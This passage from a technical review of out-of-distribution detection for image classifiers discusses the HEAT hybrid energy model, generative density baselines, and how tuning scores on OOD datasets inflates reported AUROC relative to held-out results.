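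Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, show how a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability when data are confined to low-dimensional surfaces. They combine the likelihood with an estimate of the local dimension. The problem is still open, and Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, proposes perturbing inputs more strongly the less they resemble stored ID examples.

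HEAT works on a classifier's features rather than on pixels, which avoids part of the problem. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on the features of a ResNet-18. The pixel model still rated images of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images, but the feature model did not.

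### A simple density plus a residual

Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define the energy of a feature vector z as a sum:

E(z) = E_prior(z) + E_θ(z)

The first term comes from an existing score, the prior, and stays fixed. The second, the residual, is the output of a neural network with parameters θ. In terms of densities, the network multiplies the prior density q(z) by a correction:

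p(z) = q(z) exp(−E_θ(z)) / Z

A residual of 0.69 halves the density at z relative to places where the residual is zero, and a residual of −0.69 doubles it.

HEAT uses three priors, each with its own residual network. The first is the energy of class Gaussians with a shared covariance, as in GEM. The second is the logit energy used in the energy score. The third also uses Gaussians, but on a different feature vector. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each feature, and the classifier averages each grid to get its feature vector. For the third prior, HEAT instead takes the standard deviation over each grid, which measures how unevenly the feature appears across the image.

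HEAT uses these priors because they fail on different inputs. A Gaussian density falls steadily with distance from the training data, which suits far-OOD inputs, while the logit energy benefits from what the classifier learned about telling similar classes apart.

The logit energy defines a prior density only if the features stay within a bounded region. The logits are linear in the features, so exp(−E_prior) grows without limit in some directions and its integral over the whole feature space is infinite.

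### Training against the model's own samples

HEAT trains the residual by maximum likelihood, as JEM does, but with feature vectors instead of images. The loss compares real features with features sampled from the current model:

L = average of E_θ over real features − average of E_θ over sampled features

Where the model produces more features than the data contain, training raises the energy, so future samples there become rarer.

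Langevin dynamics supplies the samples. It moves a point downhill on the energy surface and adds noise at every step:

z_new = z − (η/2) ∇E(z) + √η w

Here η is the step size, ∇E(z) is the gradient of the total energy and w is a standard normal draw. Suppose there is one feature, the prior is standard normal with energy z²/2, and the current residual is 0.3z. At z = 2 the gradient is 2 + 0.3 = 2.3. With η = 0.1, the gradient term moves the point by −0.05 × 2.3 = −0.115. If w = −0.5, the noise adds −0.158, and the point moves to 1.727. Its total energy falls from 2.60 to 2.01. If w were +0.5, the point would move to 2.043, where the energy is slightly higher than at z = 2. The noise stops the samples from all collecting at the point of lowest energy.

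HEAT's chains start from draws from the prior and run for only 20 steps. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Rambour and Thome, 2024) describes a simpler version that uses only the Gaussian prior, and shows why the starting points matter. In a two-dimensional test with nine separate clusters, an energy model without a prior failed to cover them all because its chains did not move freely between clusters. A mixture of Gaussians has a component for each cluster, so chains that start from its samples reach all of them.

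### Keeping the residual small

To keep the network from overriding the prior, Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues add a penalty equal to λ times the average squared residual over real and sampled features. They set λ to 10.

A short calculation shows how strict this is. Within one update the sampled features are fixed. Adding the penalty for both groups, the residual that minimises the loss at z is

E_θ(z) = (p_model(z) − p_in(z)) / (2λ [p_model(z) + p_in(z)])

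where p_in is the density of real features and p_model that of sampled ones. If real features are three times as common as sampled ones at some point, the best residual there is −2/(20 × 4) = −0.025. With λ = 10 it can never exceed 0.05 in size.

The Gaussian energy is on a much larger scale than the residual. For the 512 features of a ResNet-34, half the squared distance to the class mean averages 256, with a standard deviation of 16 if the features really are Gaussian. A residual of 0.05 would hardly ever change the order of two inputs. This probably explains why the paper's appendix lists a temperature of 1,000 for the Gaussian energy. If this means dividing the squared distances by 1,000, the standard deviation falls to 0.016, and the residual can reorder inputs. But the Gaussian is then about 32 times too wide in every direction, so HEAT is better understood as a Gaussian score with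 a learned adjustment than as an accurate estimate of the density.

### Combining several energies

The three corrected energies become one through a formula with a single constant, β:

E_β = (1/β) log Σ_k exp(β E_k)

As β approaches 0, the ranking becomes that of the sum of the energies. Adding energies multiplies densities, so an input that is very unlikely under even one of them gets a low combined density. At β = −1 the formula is −log Σ_k exp(−E_k), which adds the densities, so one high density is enough to make the combined density high. Very large positive values of β select the highest energy, and very large negative values select the lowest.

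Two invented inputs with two energies each show the difference. Lower energy means more familiar.

| Input | Gaussian energy | Logit energy | Sum (β = 0) | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1.05 |

The sum ranks A as more familiar. With β = −1, B comes first because its logit energy is so low.

Before combining the energies, Lafon and colleagues subtract each one's average over the training data and divide by its standard deviation, so that none dominates. After this rescaling, the sum no longer corresponds exactly to a product of the three fitted densities. The rescaling also sets the relative weights of the energies using ID data alone. The main results use β = 0.

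### Training without outliers

HEAT fits its residuals without outlier data. Lafon and colleagues argue that no collection of outliers is representative, and that a detector fitted to one collection may be biased towards the kind of input it contains.

HEAT and energy fine-tuning both compare real inputs with a second group, but HEAT uses sampled features instead of outliers. These samples come from a density fitted to ID data, so they carry no information about what the test images will look like. Any improvement over the Gaussian score must then come from better use of the same ID data. An improvement from energy fine-tuning doesn't show this, because its outliers may resemble the test sets.

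OOD images could still have influenced the constants. λ = 10 is close to the value that gave the lowest FPR95 on CIFAR-10, and measuring FPR95 requires OOD images. Any influence is probably small, because HEAT used the same settings for both CIFAR datasets and a wide range of values worked.

### Results

Lafon and colleagues used a ResNet-34 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1k. The CIFAR averages cover six OOD datasets: the other CIFAR dataset, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN, Places, Textures and SVHN. The ImageNet averages cover iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. DICE computes the energy score after removing the less important weights of the last layer.

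| FPR95 / AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 48.2 / 91.2 | 76.1 / 78.8 | 65.1 / 82.7 |
| Energy score | 32.6 / 91.8 | 74.3 / 79.0 | 57.7 / 87.0 |
| Gaussian density | 35.1 / 93.3 | 66.2 / 81.3 | 49.7 / 88.0 |
| KNN | 33.0 / 93.7 | 69.2 / 81.4 | 55.0 / 84.7 |
| ViM | 28.8 / 93.4 | 68.8 / 82.0 | 48.4 / 89.6 |
| DICE | 32.8 / 91.3 | 75.2 / 77.6 | 35.9 / 90.9 |
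| HEAT | 23.5 / 94.8 | 63.9 / 83.0 | 34.4 / 92.6 |

(The paper's table prints an AUROC of 92.0 for HEAT on ImageNet, but the four results average 92.6, the figure in its text.)

HEAT has the best average in every column, but on ImageNet its lead in FPR95 over DICE comes entirely from Textures, where HEAT reached 5.9% and DICE 32.6%. The Gaussian density without the residual reached 5.8% there. DICE had the lower FPR95 on the other three datasets, with the largest gap, 11 points, on Places. Replacing the logit energy with DICE inside HEAT lowered its average FPR95 to 31.7%.

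HEAT's gains on CIFAR-100 were also uneven. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, its FPR95 was 83.7%, worse than the softmax score's 80.0%. Most of HEAT's advantage over the softmax score came from Textures and SVHN, where the Gaussian density was already strong.

### Correction and combination separately

The next table separates the two parts of the method.

| Average FPR95 | CIFAR-10: prior | Corrected | CIFAR-100: prior | Corrected |
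|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian density | 35.1 | 31.5 | 66.2 | 64.9 |
| Gaussian density, standard-deviation features | 32.7 | 30.7 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Logit energy | 32.6 | 31.0 | 74.3 | 72.6 |
| All three combined | – | 23.5 | – | 63.9 |

The residual improved every prior on average, but only by 1 to 4 points. It sometimes made detection worse on far-OOD data. For example, with the Gaussian prior on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on Textures rose from 36.7% to 37.9%.

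The paper's introduction reports larger gains from the correction on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, 4.7 points for the Gaussian prior and 3.2 for the logit energy. In the detailed results, the averages over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet fall by about 4.9 points for the Gaussian prior and 1.2 for the logit energy, so the introduction is roughly right about the first gain but overstates the second.

Combining the corrected energies helped more on CIFAR-10, where it cut FPR95 by another 7 points from the best corrected energy. Combining just the standard-deviation features and the logit energy gave nearly all of that gain, reaching 23.6%. On CIFAR-100, the combination gained only one point over the corrected Gaussian density. The tables do not include a combination of the three uncorrected priors, which would show how much of the final result depends on learning. If most of the gain comes from the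 priors' different strengths, a sum of fixed scores might do nearly as well.

The method is not very sensitive to its constants. On CIFAR-10, values of λ from 2 to 50 improved on the Gaussian prior. At λ = 100 the results approached those of the prior, as expected, because the best residual cannot exceed 0.005. When λ was too small, the prior had no influence and detection was poor. Performance was also stable across values of β. The best values were close to 0, and −1 did slightly better than the 0 used in the main results.

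At test time, HEAT adds about 4% to the running time of a ResNet-50. The residual networks need little computation but have many parameters. Each has six layers, and with the 2,048 units per layer used for ImageNet, it has about 21 million weights. Three of them together have more than twice as many weights as the ResNet-50 itself.

### What the prior contributes

Lafon and colleagues also trained an energy model on the same features with no prior. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-100.

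| AUROC | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Textures | SVHN | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian density alone | 73.6 | 77.0 | 92.4 | 96.4 | 81.3 |
| Energy learned from scratch | 74.8 | 79.7 | 84.5 | 91.0 | 79.5 |
| Gaussian density with residual | 74.8 | 78.5 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 82.1 |

The model without a prior did best on Tiny ImageNet but lost 5 to 8 points on the far-OOD datasets. Nothing constrains it far from the training data, whereas a Gaussian energy keeps rising with distance. Lafon, Rambour and Thome found an even larger effect in FPR95, where removing the Gaussian raised the far-OOD figure on CIFAR-100 from 27.0% to 63.0%. On CIFAR-10, where the chains had only ten classes to cover, the model without a prior had a slightly lower average FPR95, at 31.3% against 32.4%.

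The prior matters most when data are scarce. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, AUROC fell by 12 points for the energy model without a prior and by 0.3 points for the Gaussian density. The hybrid improved on the Gaussian density at every sample size tested.

Other ways of learning the density give similar results. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model from scratch on ResNet-18 features and compared it with a Gaussian that ignores correlations between features. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

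| Near-OOD / far-OOD AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 69.2 / 75.4 | 70.5 / 67.2 | 70.9 / 77.2 |
| Diffusion density | 87.3 / 91.7 | 76.2 / 79.4 | 52.2 / 63.8 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 |

The learned density was far better than the Gaussian on the CIFAR datasets but far worse on ImageNet-200, where it was close to chance on near-OOD data. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small, or insufficiently trained, for 200 classes. Someone with only ID data couldn't directly detect such a failure. A hybrid that keeps its residual small limits this risk because it can't perform much worse than its prior.

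A density model learned from scratch can detect OOD data well on some features. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a ViT-B/16 and also gave it the predicted class. Its average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k was 17.1%, close to the 16.4% that HEAT reached with the same kind of network and OOD datasets. On five other classifiers, the diffusion model's FPR95 was 8 to 16 points worse than ViM's. Ding and colleagues also found that, on features from the self-supervised network DINOv2, diffusion models that fitted the ID data better were better detectors. Li and colleagues saw the opposite when they varied the covariance of a Gaussian.

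### A fully learned energy in 2026

The strongest recent case for learning the whole energy comes from image generation. *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) introduces the Transformer Energy-Based Model (TEM), which produces images comparable in quality to those of diffusion models. TEM uses no prior and no classifier. An autoencoder first compresses each image to a 32 × 32 grid with four values per cell. A transformer processes the grid, and small networks attached at three depths each output an energy. The energy of the image is the sum of these three outputs.

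The training loss resembles HEAT's. It uses images sampled with 40 Langevin steps and penalizes squared energies to stop the energies drifting. Most sampling chains continue from stored earlier samples, and an extra term encourages the sampler to produce varied, low-energy images. Another term makes the transformer's internal features on real images resemble DINOv2's. Lee, Gladstone and Du leave this term out for sampled images because it would pull them towards the real ones while the main loss pushes them away. The largest model has 609 million parameters and took about six days to train on four graphics cards.

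For OOD detection, they computed the energy without a class label, in one pass through the network. The baselines were three generative models: DiT, a diffusion transformer; SiT, a related design; and SiT with REPA, which adds alignment with DINOv2 to the training. These models don't output an energy, so their score was the negative of the error in predicting the noise added to an image, or of the corresponding error for SiT. The last two rows of the table show results from Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues for a ResNet-50 on the same four datasets.

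| AUROC | iNaturalist | Textures | Places | SUN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 77.7 | 43.9 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| SiT | 73.3 | 42.6 | 62.1 | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| SiT with REPA | 78.0 | 43.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 54.9 |
| TEM | 90.4 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-50, softmax score | 88.4 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-50, HEAT | 94.9 | 98.7 | 86.3 | 90.7 | 92.6 |

TEM beat the other generative models on every dataset except Places, where DiT was ahead. All three baselines ranked textures as more in-distribution than ImageNet photographs, much as Glow had done with house numbers, but TEM did not. This is progress for generative models, but TEM's average is still 11 points below that of the softmax score from an ordinary ResNet-50 and 21 below HEAT's.

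TEM's energy may work well because TEM learned to imitate DINOv2 features. The control, SiT with REPA, received the same kind of alignment but did no better than SiT, so Lee, Gladstone and Du conclude that alignment alone does not explain TEM's lead. But the control also uses a different score, which weakens the comparison. Its score is noise-prediction error, which measures how well a model reconstructs an image and may make little use of features that describe the content, whereas TEM's energy comes directly from the aligned transformer. Testing a TEM trained without alignment would show whether its lead depends on alignment.

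DINOv2's own features are a much better basis for detection than TEM's energy. Ding and colleagues scored images by their distance to nearby training features from a smaller DINOv2 network, and measured an AUROC of 99.1% on iNaturalist and 91.7% on Textures, compared with 90.4% and 68.7% for TEM.

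## What a fitted score keeps on an unseen OOD dataset

HEAT learns its correction from ID data alone. Many other scores have constants or weights that researchers fitted with OOD images, often from the same datasets they then used for testing, though the test images themselves were new. A detector in use will meet OOD inputs from sources that nobody anticipated, so its performance on a dataset not used for fitting is a more useful measure.

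### Tuning on the test datasets

ODIN, the temperature-based score, comes from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Its two constants are the temperature T and ε, the size of the change it makes to the image:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

Here S(x; T) is the softmax score at temperature T. Each pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the score tends to rise more for ID images than for OOD ones. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images set aside from each OOD dataset. They tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. Hsu and colleagues point out that this gives a separate ε for each OOD dataset. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) calls this kind of test, with one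 ID and one OOD dataset, "one-vs-one" evaluation.

Liang and colleagues also tuned on one dataset and tested on another, and concluded that the choice of tuning dataset "appears to be unimportant". For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, this was true of every tuning dataset except cropped LSUN. The best ε was 0 for cropped LSUN and 0.0014 for all the others. Tuning on cropped LSUN raised the FPR95 on iSUN from 6.3% to 12.6%, which was still well below the softmax score's 37.2%.

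The full Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues has more to fit, because its layer weights come from a logistic regression on 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets. Since a user may have no OOD images, Lee and colleagues also tuned both methods on adversarial images, which are ID images with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

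| FPR95 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 79.7 | 79.6 | 81.2 |
| ODIN, tuned on the same OOD dataset | 37.3 | 50.8 | 54.4 |
| ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | 87.8 | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis, tuned on the same OOD dataset | 8.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images | 58.1 | 29.7 | 43.4 |

Without images from the test dataset, the Mahalanobis method still beat the softmax score, but its FPR95 was three to seven times as high as before. ODIN became worse than the softmax score on SVHN. But a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 detected LSUN images equally well in both settings. Adversarial images may also be a poor substitute for real OOD data, so the table does not isolate the effect of knowing the test dataset.

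In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed a test with three datasets. They fitted each detector to separate the ID dataset from one OOD dataset, then measured its accuracy on a different OOD dataset. After more than 10,000 experiments, they concluded that testing on the dataset used for fitting had made detectors look too good, and that none was reliable on larger, more realistic images. But they also chose each detector's threshold on the first OOD dataset, so even the softmax score could lose accuracy because its threshold was wrong for the second dataset, although it ranked inputs as well as before.

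### Two protocols

Lee and Kang measured the loss in AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. They split the ID test images into halves A and B and each OOD dataset t into halves t_a and t_b. They fitted each score in two ways and tested both versions on the same images.

| | Fitted on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Reported AUROC | A and t_a | B and t_b |
| Held-out AUROC | A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets | B and t_b |

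The first row follows the usual practice of testing on new images from a dataset used in the fit. Lee and Kang define inflation as the difference between the two AUROCs, averaged over the OOD datasets. Memorising individual images cannot cause it, because neither fit uses any test images.

They used 11 public ImageNet-1k classifiers, including ResNets, vision transformers and a MobileNet, and six CIFAR-100 architectures that they trained three times each. The OOD datasets were essentially the ones in OpenOOD, five for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100.

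### VarRatio, a reference with no constants

To judge what a fit adds, Lee and Kang needed a good score with nothing to tune. Their VarRatio starts from Mahalanobis++, which divides each feature vector by its length and then takes the squared Mahalanobis distance d_c(x) to each class mean. With the sign reversed, so that higher means more familiar, VarRatio is

s(x) = log Var_c d_c(x) − log min_c d_c(x)

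The variance is taken over the classes. Suppose two inputs have squared distances of (10, 30, 35) and (10, 12, 14) to three class means. Mahalanobis++ uses only the smallest distance, so it cannot separate them. VarRatio scores the first input 2.46 and the second −1.32, because the first is much closer to one class than to the others, while the second is almost equally far from all three.

An older score, MahaVar, combines the same two quantities as min_c d_c − α Var_c d_c, where a lower value means a more familiar input. Its constant α is hard to transfer between networks. If rescaling the features doubles every squared distance, the variance quadruples, and α must be halved to keep the same ranking. For two ResNet-50s that differed only in how they had been trained, the best α was 0.076 for one and 0.007 for the other. In VarRatio, rescaling the features adds the same constant to every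 score, so the ranking doesn't change.

VarRatio had a higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 backbones, so it is a strong baseline overall. It is weaker on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where its AUROC was 76.5%, below the softmax score's 78.1%.

### Reported and held-out AUROC

The fits range from a single constant to a neural network. The smallest sets only α in MahaVar. The next largest are weighted sums of up to 13 "channels", single numbers such as the nearest class distance, the variance of the distances, the energy and the gap between the top two logits. The largest take the whole feature vector, rescaled by the covariance, as input. The linear fits penalise large weights. Lee and Kang found the following AUROCs, averaged over backbones and OOD datasets.

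| Fit | ImageNet: reported | Held out | CIFAR-100: reported | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing tuned | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 2 channels, linear | 89.22 | 88.47 | 81.30 | 79.32 |
| 4 channels, linear | 89.51 | 88.30 | 82.16 | 79.64 |
| 8 channels, linear | 91.69 | 90.04 | 84.93 | 80.46 |
| 13 channels, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
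| 13 channels, neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| All features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| All features, neural network | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features appears to improve on VarRatio by 9.8 points, but the gain is only 2.5 points on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1. The gap between reported and held-out results is even larger in FPR95. For the same fit on ImageNet, FPR95 rises from 5.0% to 35.3% on held-out data, which is still better than VarRatio's 41.7%. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, which is worse than VarRatio's 72.7%.

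Fitting a score to OOD data does not always make it worse on an unseen dataset. On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features beat VarRatio on all 11 backbones, even when the test dataset was held out of the fit. The fits on two and four channels did slightly worse than VarRatio, but they lacked the sixth channel, the variance of the distances. This missing information may explain their results more than the fitting does.

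The inflation is not ordinary overfitting from too many parameters. Lee and Kang kept the 13 channels and replaced the linear fit with networks of increasing size, up to about 540,000 parameters. On ImageNet, the reported AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the held-out AUROC stayed close to 90%. Changing the fit's inputs had a much larger effect.

### Recognising a dataset by its classes

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize zebras, dogs and trucks, and one OOD dataset consists of striped patterns whose squared distances to the three classes might be (6, 15, 18). A fitted score can separate these patterns from most ID images by treating closeness to the zebra class as evidence that an image is OOD. That rule would not help with a second OOD dataset of metal surfaces, whose distances might be (18, 15, 6). Sorting each list from smallest to largest gives (6, 15, 18) for both, so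 a score fitted to the sorted distances can learn only patterns that do not depend on particular classes.

Lee and Kang made this comparison using the distances to all 1,000 or 100 classes. Both versions also included the squared length of the rescaled feature vector and used the same linear fitting method.

| Input | ImageNet: reported | Held out | CIFAR-100: reported | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
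| Sorted distances | 92.05 | 88.94 | 86.85 | 80.02 |
| Unsorted distances | 98.44 | 90.11 | 92.95 | 76.12 |

The unsorted version had more inflation on all 17 backbones. Since both versions contain the same numbers, the extra inflation must come from the information about which distance belongs to which class. A second experiment compared the 13 channels with 13 random directions in feature space, which, unlike the channels, can reveal class identity. On ImageNet, the inflation was 10.9 points for the random directions and 1.9 for the channels.

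Class identity can still be useful. On ImageNet, unsorted distances gave a held-out AUROC about one point higher than sorted ones, but this advantage reversed when Lee and Kang used a fixed penalty on large weights. The difference in inflation remained under every setting they tried.

This fits the earlier result that an ideal detector trained against outliers learns the ratio of ID density to the density of those particular outliers.

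### The inflation as a length and an angle

For a linear score, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the inflation. It assumes that the ID data and every OOD dataset have the same covariance. Choose coordinates in which this covariance is the identity, and let Δ_t be the vector from the ID mean to the mean of OOD dataset t. A linear score with weights w separates the two groups by

wᵀΔ_t / ‖w‖

standard deviations. If the fit uses dataset t, the best w points along Δ_t, and the separation is the full length ‖Δ_t‖. If the fit uses only the other datasets, w points along their average displacement Δ̄. With θ_t as the angle between Δ_t and Δ̄, the separation is then ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t. The loss from holding out the dataset is therefore

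‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

If both groups are Gaussian, a separation of D gives an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows three cases with ‖Δ_t‖ = 2.

| cos θ_t | Reported AUROC | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| 0.4 | 92.1 | 71.4 |
| 0 | 92.1 | 50.0 |

On ImageNet, the cosine averaged 0.91 for inputs that hid class identity and 0.42 for inputs that revealed it. Across 274 combinations of input and backbone, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.97. The formula and the measurement use the same OOD datasets, so the correlation mainly confirms that the linear approximation is good. Nobody can compute the angle with only one OOD dataset, or for a dataset they have not seen.

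The formula also helps explain why the held-out AUROC can rise along with the inflation. On ImageNet, the displacement for the 13 channels averaged about 1.61 in length, with a cosine of 0.89, which gives a held-out separation of about 1.4. For all the features, the length was about 3.55 and the cosine 0.49, which gives about 1.7. The fit on all features points in a worse direction, but its greater length more than compensates. The angles were less favourable on CIFAR-100, where the average cosine with unsorted distances was 0.32, compared with 0.44 on ImageNet.

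Under the formula, the cosine can be zero, which leaves the score at chance, or negative, which reverses the ranking. Lee and Kang cite *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) for the general point that a rule fitted against one OOD distribution has no theoretical guarantee of working on another.

### Why a single constant did no harm

For the earlier table, Lee and Kang chose the one constant separately for each test dataset. OpenOOD users normally choose a constant once, on a designated validation dataset (OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100), and apply it to all the test datasets. Lee and Kang compared this approach with choosing the constant on all the test datasets except the one being scored.

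| AUROC with one constant | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen on the designated dataset | 89.40 | 80.74 |
| Chosen on the other test datasets | 89.41 | 80.73 |

Even a single fitted constant can inflate results. When Lee and Kang chose α on each test dataset in turn, the inflation was 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. It disappeared when they chose α on the designated dataset, so the inflation from a single constant depends on which dataset is used to choose it. Even choosing α on the test datasets caused little inflation, probably because α only sets the balance between two quantities that do not indicate which class an input is near. GEN's two constants act on sorted probabilities, which do not indicate the class either, but this experiment did not measure their inflation.

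The first row is not purely a test on unseen sources, because each designated dataset is also one of the test datasets. The averages also don't show that, on CIFAR-100, the difference between the two choices ranged from −1.2 to +0.5 points across architectures.

The constant also added little over VarRatio, which has none. With the designated dataset, it gained 0.3 points on ImageNet and lost 0.1 on CIFAR-100. Most of the improvement over Mahalanobis++ came from including the variance, and a fixed formula can also include it.

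### What the experiment leaves open

Energy is one of the 13 channels, but none of the fits in Lee and Kang changes the energy formula itself, for example by tuning its temperature. All the fits use OOD data, so the results do not apply directly to scores such as HEAT, which are fitted without it. The results also do not cover energy fine-tuning, which changes the network's features and uses a much larger and more varied collection of outliers.

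Fitting on a wider variety of OOD datasets might reduce the problem. When Lee and Kang increased the number of OOD datasets in the fit from one to four on ImageNet, the held-out AUROC with unsorted distances rose from 84.8% to 90.1%. On CIFAR-100, going from one dataset to five raised it from 67.0% to 76.1%. Both figures were still rising when they had no more datasets to add.

### Tuning without OOD data

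Another approach is to make a tuning set from the training data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) remove some classes from the training set, train a new classifier on the rest and treat the removed classes as OOD. They repeat this with different random sets of classes and choose the constants with the highest average AUROC. They then use those constants with the original classifier, which was trained on every class.

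This assumes that the best constants are similar for the new classifiers and the original one, and that a detector tuned on the removed classes, which closely resemble the remaining ones, also works on far-OOD inputs.

Mondal and colleagues tested five detectors. Four change the features and then compute the energy score, so their experiment is closer to a test of parametric energy scores than Lee and Kang's was. ReAct and ASH have one constant each. VRA has three, which control how it removes small feature values, raises medium ones and caps large ones. PLF has seven, which define the piecewise linear function it applies to every feature. The fifth detector, KNN, has one constant, the number of neighbours.

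The alternatives were to tune on images of random noise or on adversarial images. On CIFAR-100, PLF's average AUROC over six OOD datasets was 67.6% after tuning on noise, 80.1% with adversarial images and 80.9% with removed classes. For ReAct, the figures were 76.8%, 79.2% and 80.7%. An unsuitable tuning set thus cost about 13 points with seven constants and 4 with one. KNN's AUROC hardly changed. (The text says that removing classes was best for PLF on all five OOD datasets with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, but the table shows it was best on three.)

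The next table compares the method with OpenOOD's usual tuning on real OOD images, for the same ResNet-50.

| Near-OOD / far-OOD AUROC | Constants | Tuned on OpenImage-O | Tuned on removed classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 77.38 / 93.67 | 77.44 / 92.64 |
| ASH | 1 | 78.17 / 95.74 | 78.22 / 95.26 |
| KNN | 1 | 71.10 / 90.18 | 71.48 / 89.93 |
| VRA | 3 | 77.75 / 94.89 | 75.29 / 91.85 |
| PLF | 7 | 76.82 / 95.27 | 78.08 / 91.90 |

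Mondal and colleagues describe the results as generally comparable. That is fair for the detectors with one constant, which lost at most about a point. VRA and PLF lost about three points on far-OOD data, which casts doubt on the second assumption for detectors with more constants to tune. The comparison slightly favours OpenOOD's tuning because OpenImage-O is also one of the three far-OOD test sets.

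The method also takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues used 50 splits of the classes, each with its own classifier. Lee and Kang used the method to choose α on CIFAR-100, where it did worse than VarRatio and the chosen value varied tenfold between splits.

### Redrawing the ID data

A score estimated only from ID data still depends on which ID examples are in the sample. Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*. They kept the network and the test input fixed, redrew each class's reference images with replacement 200 times, and recorded the standard deviation of the score, which they call the verdict instability.

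Their score is the distance from the input to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty for inputs unusually close to the overall mean. Ignoring the penalty, the instability is approximately

T(x) ≈ σ(u) / √n_c

where n_c is the number of reference images in the nearest class c, u is the direction from that class's mean to the input, and σ(u) is the standard deviation of the class's features along u. The formula follows from the usual error of an average. An average of n_c points has a standard error of σ(u)/√n_c along u, and to a first approximation only movement in that direction changes the distance.

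For example, if σ(u) is 2, the instability is 0.1 with 400 reference images and 0.2 with 100. If the input's score is 0.15 from the threshold, a new sample of reference images would change whether the input is classified as OOD about 7% of the time with 400 images and 23% with 100.

With the penalty included, the formula explained 82% to 97% of the variation in measured instability on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1k and DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images. DermaMNIST's classes had from 80 to 4,693 reference images each. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average, the share explained fell from 92% to 28%. A detector's decisions can therefore be much less reproducible for rare classes than for common ones.

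Unfamiliar inputs did not generally have the least stable scores. Features vary much more in some directions than in others, and ID images mostly differ from their class mean along the high-variance directions. Far-OOD images differ in many directions, most of which have low variance, so redrawing the sample changes their scores less. As a result, when the inputs with the least familiar Mahalanobis scores were set aside, the average instability of the rest was higher than if the same number had been removed at random, by 3.9% on CIFAR-100, 3.2% on ImageNet and 13.1% on DermaMNIST. With the energy score, instability was 2.0% higher on CIFAR-100 and 3.0% higher on ImageNet, but 14.3% lower on DermaMNIST, where class sizes are very unequal.

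These figures measure how much a score moves, not whether the resulting OOD decision is right or how often that decision changes. A far-OOD input may have an unstable score that is still so far from the threshold that no new sample would change the decision. Lee and Kang also resampled only their own distance score and compared the others with it. Energy uses no reference set once the classifier is trained, so measuring its instability would require retraining the network on each new sample.

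## How rankings change with the backbone and the benchmark

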